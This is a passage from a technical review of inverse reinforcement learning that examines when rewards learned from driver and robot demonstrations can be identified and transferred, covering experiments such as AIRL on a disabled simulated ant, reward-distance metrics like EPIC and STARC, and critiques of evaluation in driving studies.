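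The difference between the environments can be small. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held when moves went astray with probability 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. The two experts can also be one person whose surroundings change, such as someone who drives in both July and January.

Some rewards can't be identified from any number of experts. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, one that changes on its own whatever the agent does. Suppose a driver hates rain. Steering and braking don't affect the weather, so the dislike never shows in the driving, whether the roads are dry or icy. Failing to recover it is harmless as long as the driver has no control over the weather they drive in, but it would matter to a route planner that could choose between a wet coast road and a dry inland one.

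For this reason, Rolland and colleagues also consider a weaker goal than fully identifying the reward. They give a second rank condition for when every reward that fits two experts also produces the right policy in a particular third environment. This condition holds exactly when observing an expert in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further.

We can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that a single environment can then be enough, if its actions lead to sufficiently varied outcomes. The data can sometimes refute this assumption, since many policies are not optimal for any reward of this kind. But it is a strong assumption about people, since a driver may dislike hard braking itself, wherever the car ends up.

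All of these results assume that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study finite sets of demonstrations and show that two environments can pass the rank test and still be nearly useless as a pair. In their example, the expert is rewarded for being in one of two states. The expert's actions have no effect on what happens next in the first environment, and one action has a very slight effect in the second. The expert therefore acts almost at random in both, and a reward with its sign reversed fits nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment where actions matter, a planner with the reversed reward heads for the wrong state.

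The junction has the same weakness if the second surface is a slightly damp road with a risk of 0.021. The equations c − 0.02w = 0.8 and c − 0.021w = 0.79 still give w = 10, but an error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds moves w to 0 or 20. That error corresponds to about 0.2 percentage points in how often the driver brakes late, and getting the typical error down to that size would take tens of thousands of trips. With ice as the second surface, the same error moves w by only 0.02.

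Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle between the two sets of possible shapings. If both experts are nearly optimal for the recovered reward and this angle is large, the reward transfers approximately to any dynamics. The bound on the error grows as the angle shrinks.

The guarantee is a worst-case bound and can be extremely loose. With the usual entropy bonus, a discount of 0.99 and two actions, it includes a factor of 2 to the power 102. A program would have to fit the demonstrations almost perfectly for the bound to be useful, though in practice a reward may transfer much better than the bound guarantees.

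With a single expert, they can guarantee approximate transfer only to dynamics close to the original ones. Part of the permitted error depends on how much the new dynamics differ from the original, and more data doesn't shrink it. Villin and colleagues also find two parts to the transfer error when an expert demonstrates under several dynamics. One part falls with more demonstrations. The other comes from features of the reward that can't be identified under any of those dynamics, and only demonstrations in a new kind of environment can reduce it.

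Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour introduce the problem by asking whether a reward learned from one car in one city would work for a different car in a different city. According to their results, unless the researcher restricts the reward in some other way, demonstrations from the first car alone are enough only if the second car handles much like the first.

### What new goals and maps can rule out

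The table takes the wrong reward with c = 0.8 and w = 0 through the kinds of test that researchers use.

| Test | Result | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the expert on dry roads | Both brake late 69% of the time | No |
| Held-out dry trips | The same | No |
| Scoring the policy on dry roads with the true reward | Exactly the expert's score | No |
| New destinations, with a risk of 0.02 at every junction | Both brake late 69% of the time | No |
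| New map with steep hills (risk 0.1) | 69% late, against the expert's 50% | Yes, after a few dozen approaches |
| Ice (risk 0.5) | 69% late, against the expert's 1.8% | Yes, almost at once |
| Comparing the two rewards directly | 0.8 and 0, against 1 and 10 | Yes, unless the comparison ignores potential shaping |

A researcher interested in transfer has to account for potential shaping, but one who only wants dry-road driving can reasonably ignore it, because the two rewards are equivalent on dry roads.

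Testing on new destinations does expose other errors. Suppose a driver always takes the fastest route to the airport, which is the motorway. A reward for every mile driven on that motorway would reproduce all those trips. On a trip to the stadium, the same reward would send the car onto the motorway even though another route is faster, so its route would differ from the driver's.

Now suppose the reward instead adds a bonus for every mile the car gets closer to the airport and subtracts the same amount for every mile it moves away. This is potential shaping, with nearness to the airport as the altitude. If turns have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, every route from home to the stadium earns the same total bonus, so the planner still picks the right one. The same is true for any other destination. This helps explain why one set of road costs can serve a whole city, but it also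 means that a researcher can't learn from success with new destinations whether the driver likes airports.

A new map can reveal more about the reward because it changes where actions lead. Villin and colleagues therefore treat every new maze layout as new dynamics. Even a maze with no solution can be informative. If walls cut off all the goals but leave the rest open, their simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that the squares it can reach are all worth the same.

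Still, new maps test a reward only if they change conditions relevant to it. A hundred new cities with flat, dry roads would not test the braking reward, because the chance of an overrun would be 0.02 in all of them.

### A short list of features

Most of the driving and robot papers built the reward from a short list of features instead of using a separate free number for every state and action. This reduces the ambiguity, often by a lot, because most potential-based shaping terms can't be written as a weighted sum of those features.

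Rolland and colleagues extend their rank condition to this case and give an example from finance. A firm decides how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level it can't control, which together have 400 possible combinations. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, the rank for two such firms is 552, below the 799 needed, as expected when a variable such as productivity is exogenous. The researchers then restrict the reward to a weighted sum of three known features: sales, remaining capital and new investment. The condition now holds, and the program recovers the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly, with no leftover constant.

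It worked because the researchers had built the true reward from those same three features. The theorem assumes that the true reward is one of the candidate rewards. The rank calculation uses only the features and the dynamics, so it can't show whether that assumption holds.

When the feature list at the junction includes both braking early and overrunning, different weights fit the dry-road trips equally well. If the designer forgets about overruns and lists only early braking, the dry trips determine the single weight uniquely as c = 0.8, and the resulting reward fits those trips perfectly. But on ice, the car brakes late 69% of the time, while the expert almost always brakes early.

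More data would make the program more confident in this answer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for rewards built from a fixed list of features, the estimated weights approach the best-fitting ones as demonstrations accumulate, even if no weighting of those features describes the expert correctly. This guarantee is useful for imitation, but a designer who wants to know whether the list is complete needs other evidence, such as the driver's own explanation or what happens in winter.

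## What happens when the recovered reward itself is tested?

In a simulator, a researcher can change the road or the vehicle, keep the recovered reward and see whether it still leads to good behaviour. In the best-known experiments of this kind, the robots were simulated and the researchers wrote the true reward themselves, so they could score the results exactly. Some of the recovered rewards transferred well, but a method's imitation score was a poor predictor of which ones would.

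### A four-legged robot with two bad legs

The test works like this:

1. Write a reward and train an expert policy on it.
2. Record the expert and hide the reward from the IRL program.
3. Run IRL in the original environment and keep the recovered reward.
4. Change the environment or the robot's body.
5. Train a new policy there, using only the recovered reward.
6. Score the new policy with the true reward, next to a policy trained on the true reward in the same altered conditions.

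The comparison in step 6 matters because a damaged robot may do worse than a healthy one even with a perfect reward.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on two tasks that later papers have reused. Their method, adversarial IRL or AIRL, trains a policy and a second program called a discriminator against each other. The discriminator tries to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and the policy tries to fool it. The discriminator has a particular form:

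$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. The recovered reward is g, and h is a potential, included to absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in g. After training, the researchers transfer g and discard h.

When the learner matches the expert perfectly, D is one half everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. Used as a reward, this transfers no better than a cloned policy. If g could depend on the action, it could represent f on its own and h would be unnecessary. Fu and colleagues therefore let g depend only on the state. They prove that g then equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, and the states are sufficiently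 connected.

The first test used small random problems with 16 states and four actions. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward, and that reward still gave the best policy after the transition probabilities changed. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

The next task was a maze where an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The way around was on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked.

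The last task used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The reward was learned from a healthy ant running forwards, then tested on an ant whose two front legs had been disabled and shrunk. The healthy ant faces sideways as it runs, but the disabled one has to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. It learned to do this with the state-only reward, scoring an average of 130.3 under the true reward over five runs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

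Fu and colleagues also tested a policy trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses a similar contest but doesn't try to recover a reward. The policy scored −58.8 when moved to the disabled ant without retraining.

This is evidence for learning a reward, because the ant trained on the recovered reward developed a gait that the expert had never demonstrated. But its score of 130.3 is only 41% of what the same body achieved with the true reward. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that its rewards "still produce optimal or near-optimal behavior" in altered environments.

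Fu and colleagues also ran an ordinary imitation benchmark. On the ant, GAIL scored 1,358.7, state-action AIRL 1,238.6 and state-only AIRL 1,089.3, against 1,537.9 for the expert. By these scores, GAIL ranks first of the three methods and state-only AIRL, the version that transferred, ranks last. They concede that such benchmarks can be regarded as "testing on the training set".

### The same methods scored both ways

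In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated the disabled-ant test and added their own method, EAIRL. It replaces the free potential h with one based on empowerment, a measure of how much the robot's actions influence what happens next. It also uses empowerment to adjust the policy during training. The researchers argue that this stops the policy from fitting the demonstrations too closely, and so leads to a better reward. EAIRL's reward can depend on the action.

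In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) compared more methods, giving each a single expert trajectory. Their method, ML-IRL, alternates between improving the policy slightly and adjusting the reward to make the expert's actions more probable. Among the other methods, f-IRL fits a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. IQ-Learn derives a reward from a learned function that scores each action by its long-term value.

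The table shows each method's imitation score on the healthy ant and its transfer score on the disabled one. The scales differ between papers, so each score is best compared with the reference score in the same cell.

| Method | Imitation score (expert's score) | Transfer score (score with the true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues: AIRL, state-only | 1,089.3 (1,537.9) | 130.3 (315.5) |
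| Qureshi and colleagues: AIRL, state-only | 271.3 (935.1) | 175.5 (432.7) |
| Qureshi and colleagues: AIRL, state-action | 645.9 (935.1) | 46.1 (432.7) |
| Qureshi and colleagues: EAIRL | 641.1 (935.1) | 348.4 (432.7) |
| Zeng and colleagues: IQ-Learn | 4,362.9 (5,926.2) | −1.0 (320.2) |
| Zeng and colleagues: f-IRL | 4,571.7 (5,926.2) | 156.5 (320.2) |
| Zeng and colleagues: ML-IRL, state-only | 4,675.3 (5,926.2) | 187.7 (320.2) |

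The most striking contrast is between state-action AIRL and EAIRL, which both score about 69% of the expert's score when imitating it on the ant. On the disabled ant, state-action AIRL's reward leads to 11% of the reference score and EAIRL's to 81%. An imitation test would have given no reason to prefer either reward.

Qureshi and colleagues' state-action version of AIRL imitates the healthy ant more than twice as well as their state-only version, but the state-only version transfers almost four times as well.

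However, a state-only reward can't fully express the ant's true reward, which includes a penalty for using large forces at the joints. Qureshi and colleagues report that ants trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. Restricting the reward to states helped AIRL transfer even though the true reward also depends on actions, and EAIRL did better without the restriction. EAIRL's empowerment term favours some of the candidate rewards over others, and the ones it favoured suited this particular injury, but the demonstrations remain ambiguous about the reward.

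In Zeng and colleagues' results, the three imitation scores are within 7% of each other, while the transfer scores range from zero to 59% of the reference. The contrast is less certain for IQ-Learn, because its row combines results from two sets of experiments. Zeng and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published score on the ant, so they copied that score from the original paper. They also list a transfer score of 130.3 for AIRL, the same score Fu and colleagues reported, so it probably isn't an independent replication.

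The paper's best imitation score on the ant task, 4,984.3, came from a state-action version of ML-IRL. That version isn't in the transfer table because Zeng and colleagues recommend state-action rewards for imitation and state-only rewards for transfer. This is sensible engineering, but it means the best imitation score and the best transfer score come from different rewards.

They also tried transferring the expert's recording to the disabled ant instead of the reward, and running IRL again there. ML-IRL scored 221.5 this way, compared with 187.7 for the transferred reward, and f-IRL improved from 156.5 to 188.9. On this task, then, both methods scored higher with the recording than with the reward extracted from it, contrary to Ng and Russell's argument that the reward is the thing worth transferring to a new situation. However, transferring the recording requires a new round of IRL for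 each new body.

### How much depends on the details

AIRL can do well on one altered ant and badly on another. In *oIRL* (2020), where the ant had to crawl sideways, AIRL averaged 134.3 over 100 runs when one leg was shorter than normal, and −11.6 when all the legs were twice as long.

Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead changed the learning algorithm, combining AIRL's discriminator with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses old experience and so needs less new data. He used one configuration for both imitation and transfer because earlier work had used different ones. The method imitated the healthy ant well, but its reward failed to teach the disabled ant to walk. In the altered maze, the agent reached the goal, though performance varied a lot between runs.

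SAC with the true reward averaged 1,089 on the disabled ant, so neither the body nor the algorithm made walking impossible. Arnob leaves open the possibility that his method can pass the test. He points out that the altered ant has two shrunken legs and two enlarged ones, and that this particular shape may have made relearning easier for Fu and colleagues.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers another explanation. It varied the algorithm used to learn the reward and the algorithm used to train the new policy. In one group of tests, rewards learned with PPO, an older method, transferred well whichever algorithm trained the new policy, while rewards learned with SAC did poorly with both. Arnob had used SAC. If this explains his result, whether a reward transfers depends partly on the choice of learning algorithm, which has nothing to do with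 what the expert wanted.

A low transfer score can also mean that a reward is hard to learn from. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an agent that has to reach the centre of a flat area. The four demonstrations form an X. AIRL learned a reward that peaked near the goal, but it was high along the X and low everywhere else, so an agent starting between the arms had nothing to guide it. After as much training as it had taken to learn the reward, the agent often ended far from the goal, but after three times as much it got close.

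Both kinds of fault matter to someone who wants a working robot. Someone who wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve should care mainly about where the reward is highest, and needs to train the new policy long enough to find where that is.

Szot and colleagues' own method, BC-IRL, adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it takes the same actions as the expert. This is an imitation criterion, but because the policy explores while it learns, the reward also has to guide it in places the expert never visited. On the X task, BC-IRL learned a reward that rises smoothly towards the centre from every direction.

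The next test used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within ten centimetres of a target. The arm stayed the same throughout, so this was a new-task test. The 100 demonstrations had targets in a cube with 20-centimetre sides, while the hardest test used a cube with 55-centimetre sides, about 21 times the volume.

| Success rate | AIRL | BC-IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Same targets as in training | 96% | 100% |
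| Medium test, new policy trained on the reward | 94% | 100% |
| Medium test, old policy without retraining | 57% | 70% |
| Hardest test, new policy trained on the reward | 34% | 76% |
| Hardest test, old policy without retraining | 38% | 48% |

The two methods performed almost equally well on the training targets. On the medium test, AIRL's reward did far better than keeping the old policy. On the hardest test it did no better, while BC-IRL's reward still worked about three-quarters of the time. That success rate is an average over only three training runs and varied noticeably between them, but the gap between the two methods is large.

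### Choosing where to watch the expert

In all the experiments so far, the program learned from an expert in one set of conditions. Two papers from 2026 approach transfer differently. Villin and colleagues let the program choose the conditions in which the expert demonstrates. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues study how best to use one given set of demonstrations in a known new environment.

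Villin and colleagues' program estimates how much each available environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, then selects the most informative one for the next demonstration. They gave it ten small artificial environments, each with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested the learned behaviour in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss compared with the expert. They ran this test with a set of training environments that all differed from each other to a similar degree, and again with a more uneven set.

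| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly varied training set | Worst loss × 100, unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, program chooses the environment | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, environments take turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the training environments are evenly varied, watching the expert in several of them matters far more than choosing carefully which ones to use. Choosing helps more when some environments are near-duplicates. In a separate experiment with 100 mazes, the program did as well with 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes as it did with 100 demonstrations when it took the mazes in turn.

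The last two rows weaken the usual argument for IRL. With demonstrations from a single environment, learning a reward and re-optimising it did worse on unfamiliar dynamics than copying the expert's actions. This is probably because the rewards had a separate number for every state and action, which left plenty of room for shaping that suited only the training environment. A planner in a new environment then optimises that shaping as if it were a goal, while the cloned policy avoids this problem because it doesn't plan.

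AIRL's state-only reward did beat a copied policy on the disabled ant, so results from one environment don't support a general conclusion about IRL. Villin and colleagues' worlds are also tiny, and their expert is exactly optimal apart from a known amount of randomness; they leave larger problems to future work. The version of their program in the table, which had the lowest losses, skips the warm-up phase that their guarantees require.

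Hao and colleagues study the statistical errors that arise when a reward is transferred to a new environment. The obvious method estimates the reward from demonstrations, then treats it as fixed while planning in the new environment, so any error in the estimate carries over into the planning. Their alternative solves the equations for both environments together, so that the reward estimate can adjust to the planning problem. Small errors in solving the original environment's equations then largely cancel, rather than affecting the result in proportion to their size. Errors from limited data in the new environment remain. They tested both approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment and report that the results agree with the theory.

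This improves the use of a reward that the researcher has already singled out. Hao and colleagues single it out by fixing the average reward in each state under some chosen policy, which they call anchoring. The researcher can't tell from the demonstrations whether the anchor is right. At the junction, an anchor that sets the reward for being over the line to zero fits the dry trips perfectly. Their method would then estimate the reward singled out by that anchor more accurately, but the car would still brake late on ice.

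### Comparing rewards without driving

If the true reward is available, a researcher can compare it directly with the recovered one without training a new policy. The comparison should ignore harmless differences, such as every reward being doubled, which simple subtraction would count as errors. Three measures are designed to remove these differences before comparing the rewards.

Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed the first, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, in 2020. It replaces each reward R with a standard version:

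$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \text{average of } \big( \gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S') \big)$$

S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. Potential shaping cancels out of this expression. EPIC then samples transitions and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Doubling a reward doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

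EPIC takes little compute because it needs only the two rewards and the sampling distributions, not a model of the dynamics. But the random pairs include impossible transitions, such as a car crossing town in a tenth of a second. A neural network that wasn't trained on such jumps may give them any reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Blake Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with DARD, which standardises rewards in a similar way but needs a model of the dynamics to draw the next states from.

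STARC, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a family of measures. Each one removes shaping, scales what is left to a standard size and measures the distance between the results. One way to remove shaping uses the returns V that some fixed policy would earn from each state:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \text{average over } s' \text{ of } \big( R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \big)$$

This also requires the dynamics, both for the average and for V, but a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order under those dynamics. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much someone could lose by optimising one reward in place of the other.

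The junction shows why it matters which dynamics go in. The true reward charges 1 for braking early and 10 for an overrun, while the wrong one charges 0.8 and 0. Let the fixed policy be to brake early every time. The only entry that isn't zero is then the advantage of braking late:

| Surface | True reward | Wrong reward | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (risk 0.02) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 and 1 |
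| Ice (risk 0.5) | 1 − 5 = −4 | 0.8 | −1 and 1 |

The distance is zero on the dry road and as large as it can be on ice, and both values are correct. A researcher who calculates it with the training dynamics will learn only that the reward is fine for the training road, which an imitation test could have shown. To test transfer, the researcher has to use the dynamics of the place where the reward will be used. EPIC doesn't use the dynamics and would give some difference between these two rewards on any surface, but the size of that difference would depend on how often the chosen sample includes overruns.

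Researchers often use a simpler test, measuring how close the recovered feature weights are to the true ones. In *Do We Use the Right Measure?* (2022), Nils Wilde and Javier Alonso-Mora found cases where this test misleads. In their path-planning example, two estimates are equally close to the user's weights, but which one gives better paths depends on the task.

Two reward estimates with errors of the same size can lead to different choices. Suppose a user's reward function penalises a delivery robot 1 point per metre travelled, plus 2 points per metre of rough ground and 2 per metre spent near people. Estimate A wrongly sets the rough-ground penalty at 1, and estimate B wrongly sets the penalty for being near people at 1. The robot has to choose between a ten-metre path with four metres of rough ground and a smooth detour of 16 metres. Under the user's reward function, the path's penalty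 is 18 and the detour's is 16, so the detour is better. Estimate B gives the same totals, but estimate A puts the path at 14, so a robot using it takes the path. If those four metres are crowded instead of rough, estimate A leads to the right choice and estimate B to the wrong one.

Good performance on one set of tasks isn't a safe substitute for weights close to the user's, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora also argue. If a researcher tested estimate A only on routes past crowds, it would look perfect, but the robot would later drive over rough ground that the user wanted it to avoid.

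### A test for a real car

None of these distances can compare a recovered reward with a real driver's, because nobody has the driver's reward to put into the formula. The last step of Fu and colleagues' test has the same problem. Fresh demonstrations can stand in for the missing reward. Suppose a researcher has recovered a reward from someone driving an empty van on a test track. A practical test could go as follows:

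1. Check that the reward reproduces the driver's behaviour in the empty van. This isn't a formality, since the driver models that Siebinga and colleagues tested chose the right manoeuvre in only about 40% of the scenes they had learned from.
2. Collect several other rewards that fit the same recordings about equally well, for example by rerunning the method with a different learning algorithm. Use a simulator, or a STARC distance between the candidates, to find a change to the van that would make them disagree.
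3. Make that change, and have a different person drive the van around to measure how it now brakes and steers.
4. Optimise the original reward for the altered van in simulation, and save the predicted behaviour before the original driver gets in.
5. Let the original driver practise until their driving settles down, then record them with the same instructions as before.
6. Compare the prediction with the new recordings, manoeuvre by manoeuvre and then by distances and timings.

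The change could be a heavy load, a wet surface or a steering wheel that needs more turning for the same bend. It has to alter what the van can do without altering what the driver wants. Sandbags are a good load for this reason. A load of crockery would also make the driver care about cornering gently, so a reward that was correct for the empty van would fail the test.

Practice matters because IRL assumes that the expert is roughly maximising something, and a driver who has just got into a van with unfamiliar brakes is still learning how it behaves. With a robot arm, the operator should give the new demonstrations by remote control, with a weight attached to the arm. If they guide the arm by hand, their own muscles compensate for the extra weight and the demonstration may hardly change.

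The fifth step takes most of the effort. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics lab can easily vary mass or friction, but every demonstration needs a skilled person. Even one well-chosen change would be more informative than another thousand recordings of the empty van.

Two comparisons help to interpret the result. The first is with the old policy, run unchanged in the loaded van, or in simulation if that might be dangerous. The recovered reward should predict the new recordings clearly better than the old policy does. The second is between two halves of the new recordings, which shows how much the driver varies between runs. No prediction can be expected to match the driver more closely than the two halves match each other.

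The forty-metre lane-change reward would fail this test, because a practised driver in a loaded van starts each lane change much earlier. A few dozen lane changes would expose the error. A reward that captured the driver's dislike of collisions would produce earlier lane changes in a loaded van, even if the demonstrations had never included one.

Passing this test supports using the reward after similar changes. A van that drives well with sandbags could still fail on ice, and some wrong rewards will produce driving that matches the driver's under both loads.

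A failure needs more investigation, because the cause may be poor measurements of the van or a planner that didn't find the best behaviour, rather than the reward. If neither is at fault, the researcher can try to fit a single reward to the old and new recordings together. If one fits both, the original recordings didn't contain enough information to determine the reward, and the new reward is a better candidate that needs to be tested under a third condition.

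If no reward of the chosen form fits both sets, the feature list or the model of the driver is wrong. At the junction, a designer who forgets to include overruns can adjust only the penalty for early braking. The dry trips require a penalty of 0.8 and the icy trips require −4, so no single value fits both.

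## Did this way of evaluating hide the identifiability problem?

The papers that made IRL well known in driving and robotics did not include tests like the one with the loaded van, possibly because their way of scoring hid the problem. A researcher whose car matched the expert had a good result to publish and no sign that anything was wrong with the reward.

### What the researchers said openly

The founding papers openly acknowledged the ambiguity. Abbeel and Ng warned that their algorithm might not recover the true reward, and Ziebart and colleagues called recovering the exact weights ill-posed. Later papers repeat the warning. Lazzati and colleagues call it well known that many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and list this among the main concerns about IRL.

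Many researchers also had good reason not to worry about the identifiability problem, because they wanted good behaviour or accurate predictions. Their tests suited that aim, as Google's did for route prediction.

The remaining, narrower charge is that these scores gave researchers no reason to fix the problem, and that some later researchers treated good scores as evidence about what people want.

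### A reward that always passes

In a footnote, Lazzati and colleagues give a reward that makes any expert optimal. It is 0 for every action the expert takes and −1 for every other action. If the recordings cover every situation, a program that optimises this reward will copy the driver perfectly. The reward contains no information about why the driver did anything, but it would get the same score as the true reward on an imitation test.

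Bringing this reward closer to the driver's real one would therefore not improve the score, but a change that made the reward less accurate would improve it if theKind of behavior it produced fitted the recordings slightly better.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a clear example of a behavioural test favouring a wrong answer. Their simulated experts planned with a discount of 0.99. The IRL program chose its own discount by cross-validation, as follows:

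1. Set aside 20% of the expert's recorded choices.
2. Draw 20 candidate discounts between 0 and 0.99.
3. For each candidate, learn a reward from the other 80% of the choices and find the best policy for it.
4. Keep the discount whose policy disagrees with the expert in the fewest held-out states.

They tried this on four kinds of grid task, with ten environments of each kind and two IRL methods. The best discount was below 0.99 in all four tasks, whatever the amount of data. Discounts chosen by cross-validation also worked about as well as those chosen by an "oracle" that could check every state.

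The explanation is overfitting. Xu and colleagues prove that, for rewards with a single best immediate action in each state, raising the discount factor increases the number of policies that could be optimal. With few demonstrations, more policies can then fit the data and still be wrong elsewhere. Lowering the discount factor reduces this risk but gives less weight to later consequences. The best imitation comes from balancing these two effects.

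This is a sensible way to get a better imitator. But the discount describes how much the expert cares about the future, and here a value that the researchers knew was wrong scored better on the test.

On the simulated highway, a collision ten seconds away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one when the discount is 0.99, but only about 0.003% when it is 0.9. Suppose a driver slows down because of a queue ten seconds ahead. A program with a discount of 0.9 can hardly attribute this to the queue, so it has to infer a more immediate reason, such as that the driver likes low speeds. The resulting policy could do well on held-out drives even though the reward misrepresents what the driver wants.

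Xu and colleagues say their method finds a better reward, but they judge the reward by the policy it produces. Although they had written the true rewards for all four tasks, they count wrong actions and don't compare the learned rewards with the true ones. Their theorem on reward error guarantees only that at least one of the rewards that fit the estimated expert is close to the true reward, not that the program will return that one.

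### Transferability in the introduction

In *Modeling Driver Behavior From Demonstrations in Dynamic Environments Using Spatiotemporal Lattices*, Sierra González, Erkent and colleagues introduce IRL with Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is the most transferable definition of a task. They write that many researchers therefore learn a reward first to improve generalisation, and that this has led to "impressive results" in areas such as autonomous helicopters and parking.

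Neither study tested whether a reward transfers to another machine, and the helicopter's penalties were not learned from the pilot. But a reader of this introduction could easily take the studies as evidence for Ng and Russell's claim.

Sierra González and colleagues modelled highway driving, training on 170 seconds of driving on a French two-lane highway and testing on about 150 seconds more. Their main score was a distance between the predicted and recorded trajectories. Because they had no true cost function to compare with, they followed earlier work and also reported averages such as speed and time in each lane.

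Their method had a trajectory error of 0.016. Two alternatives scored 0.031 and 0.145, but these differed in how they handled moving traffic while planning, so the comparison is between planning methods and doesn't rule out any other reward that fits the same driving.

They assumed that the driver wanted to travel at the speed limit, 36.1 metres a second, but in their results the driver made no attempt to reach it even when the road ahead was clear. They attributed the remaining mismatch partly to "high suboptimality" in the demonstrations. The driver may instead have preferred a lower speed, in which case the demonstrations were fine and the reward was wrong. They could easily have checked this by adjusting the preferred speed along with the other weights.

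The paper's conclusion claims only that the model captured the main characteristics of the demonstrated behaviour, which is fair on this evidence. The paper also calls the problem ill-posed, even though it introduces IRL as transferable.

### Reading preferences off a map

Wen, Jian and He go further in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors* and draw conclusions about what drivers want. They took recordings released by the self-driving company Waymo and extracted 264 cases of a person following an automated car and 1,376 of a person following a human driver. They sorted most of the drivers into "aggressive" and "non-aggressive" groups, then used IQ-Learn to fit a reward to each group in each situation.

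They judged the models by how well they reproduced the gap to the car in front. For non-aggressive drivers behind automated cars, IQ-Learn's error was 0.204, compared with 0.254 for GAIL, the next best method. They chose each model by its error on the test set, so these figures are probably a little optimistic for every method. GAIL's second place shows that a model can predict accurately without recovering a reward.

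Wen and colleagues then plotted the recovered rewards as coloured maps and read the brightest areas as the drivers' preferences. At speeds of 12 to 16 metres a second, the maps for non-aggressive drivers showed a preferred gap of 22 to 28 metres behind automated cars and 14 to 20 metres behind human drivers. They concluded that these drivers prefer to stay further from automated cars than from human drivers.

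The bright areas don't follow from the driving alone. Wen and colleagues used a discount of 0.975 for non-aggressive drivers. Take their recovered reward and add potential shaping, with a potential of 0 at a gap of 25 metres and −40 at 15 metres. A driver who stays at 15 metres now gets an extra

$$0.975 \times (-40) - (-40) = 1$$

at every step, while a driver who stays at 25 metres gets nothing extra. The map therefore becomes brighter at 15 metres, and a larger potential would make it brighter still. But closing up from 25 metres to 15 costs exactly as much as the later gains are worth, so the best policy, the predictions and the test scores all stay the same. IQ-Learn does settle on one of these rewards, but the choice comes from its training objective and its neural network.

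Applying the same method to both situations doesn't solve this problem. If the method resolves the ambiguity in a similar way each time, a difference between the maps reflects some difference between the recordings, but not necessarily one in the drivers' preferences.

The car in front is part of the dynamics. If automated cars brake more smoothly or more predictably than people do, a driver with unchanged preferences may follow them differently. The group averages suggest that conditions did differ:

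| Average | Non-aggressive, behind automated car | Non-aggressive, behind human | Aggressive, behind automated car | Aggressive, behind human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 21.7 m | 18.2 m | 14.1 m | 12.9 m |
| Speed | 10.8 m/s | 9.1 m/s | 9.0 m/s | 9.7 m/s |
| Time gap | 2.75 s | 2.69 s | 2.24 s | 1.98 s |
| Variation in own speed (standard deviation) | 1.02 m/s | 1.27 m/s | 1.79 m/s | 2.05 m/s |

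Both groups drove more steadily behind automated cars, perhaps because those cars drove more steadily. Non-aggressive drivers followed automated cars at a longer distance but also drove faster, so the average time gap was nearly the same. The eight-metre difference on the reward maps corresponds to more than half a second at those speeds. The averages cover all speeds, so they don't contradict the maps, but they show a much smaller difference.

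Wen and colleagues have separate evidence that behaviour changed. They fitted a standard car-following formula to each recording and compared its five parameters between the two situations. The desired time gap differed for both groups, with p-values of 0.022 and 0.003. They ran ten comparisons, so a few results just under 0.05 could be chance, but the result of 0.003 is harder to dismiss. This supports a change in how people drive, at least for the aggressive group, but doesn't establish that what they want changed.

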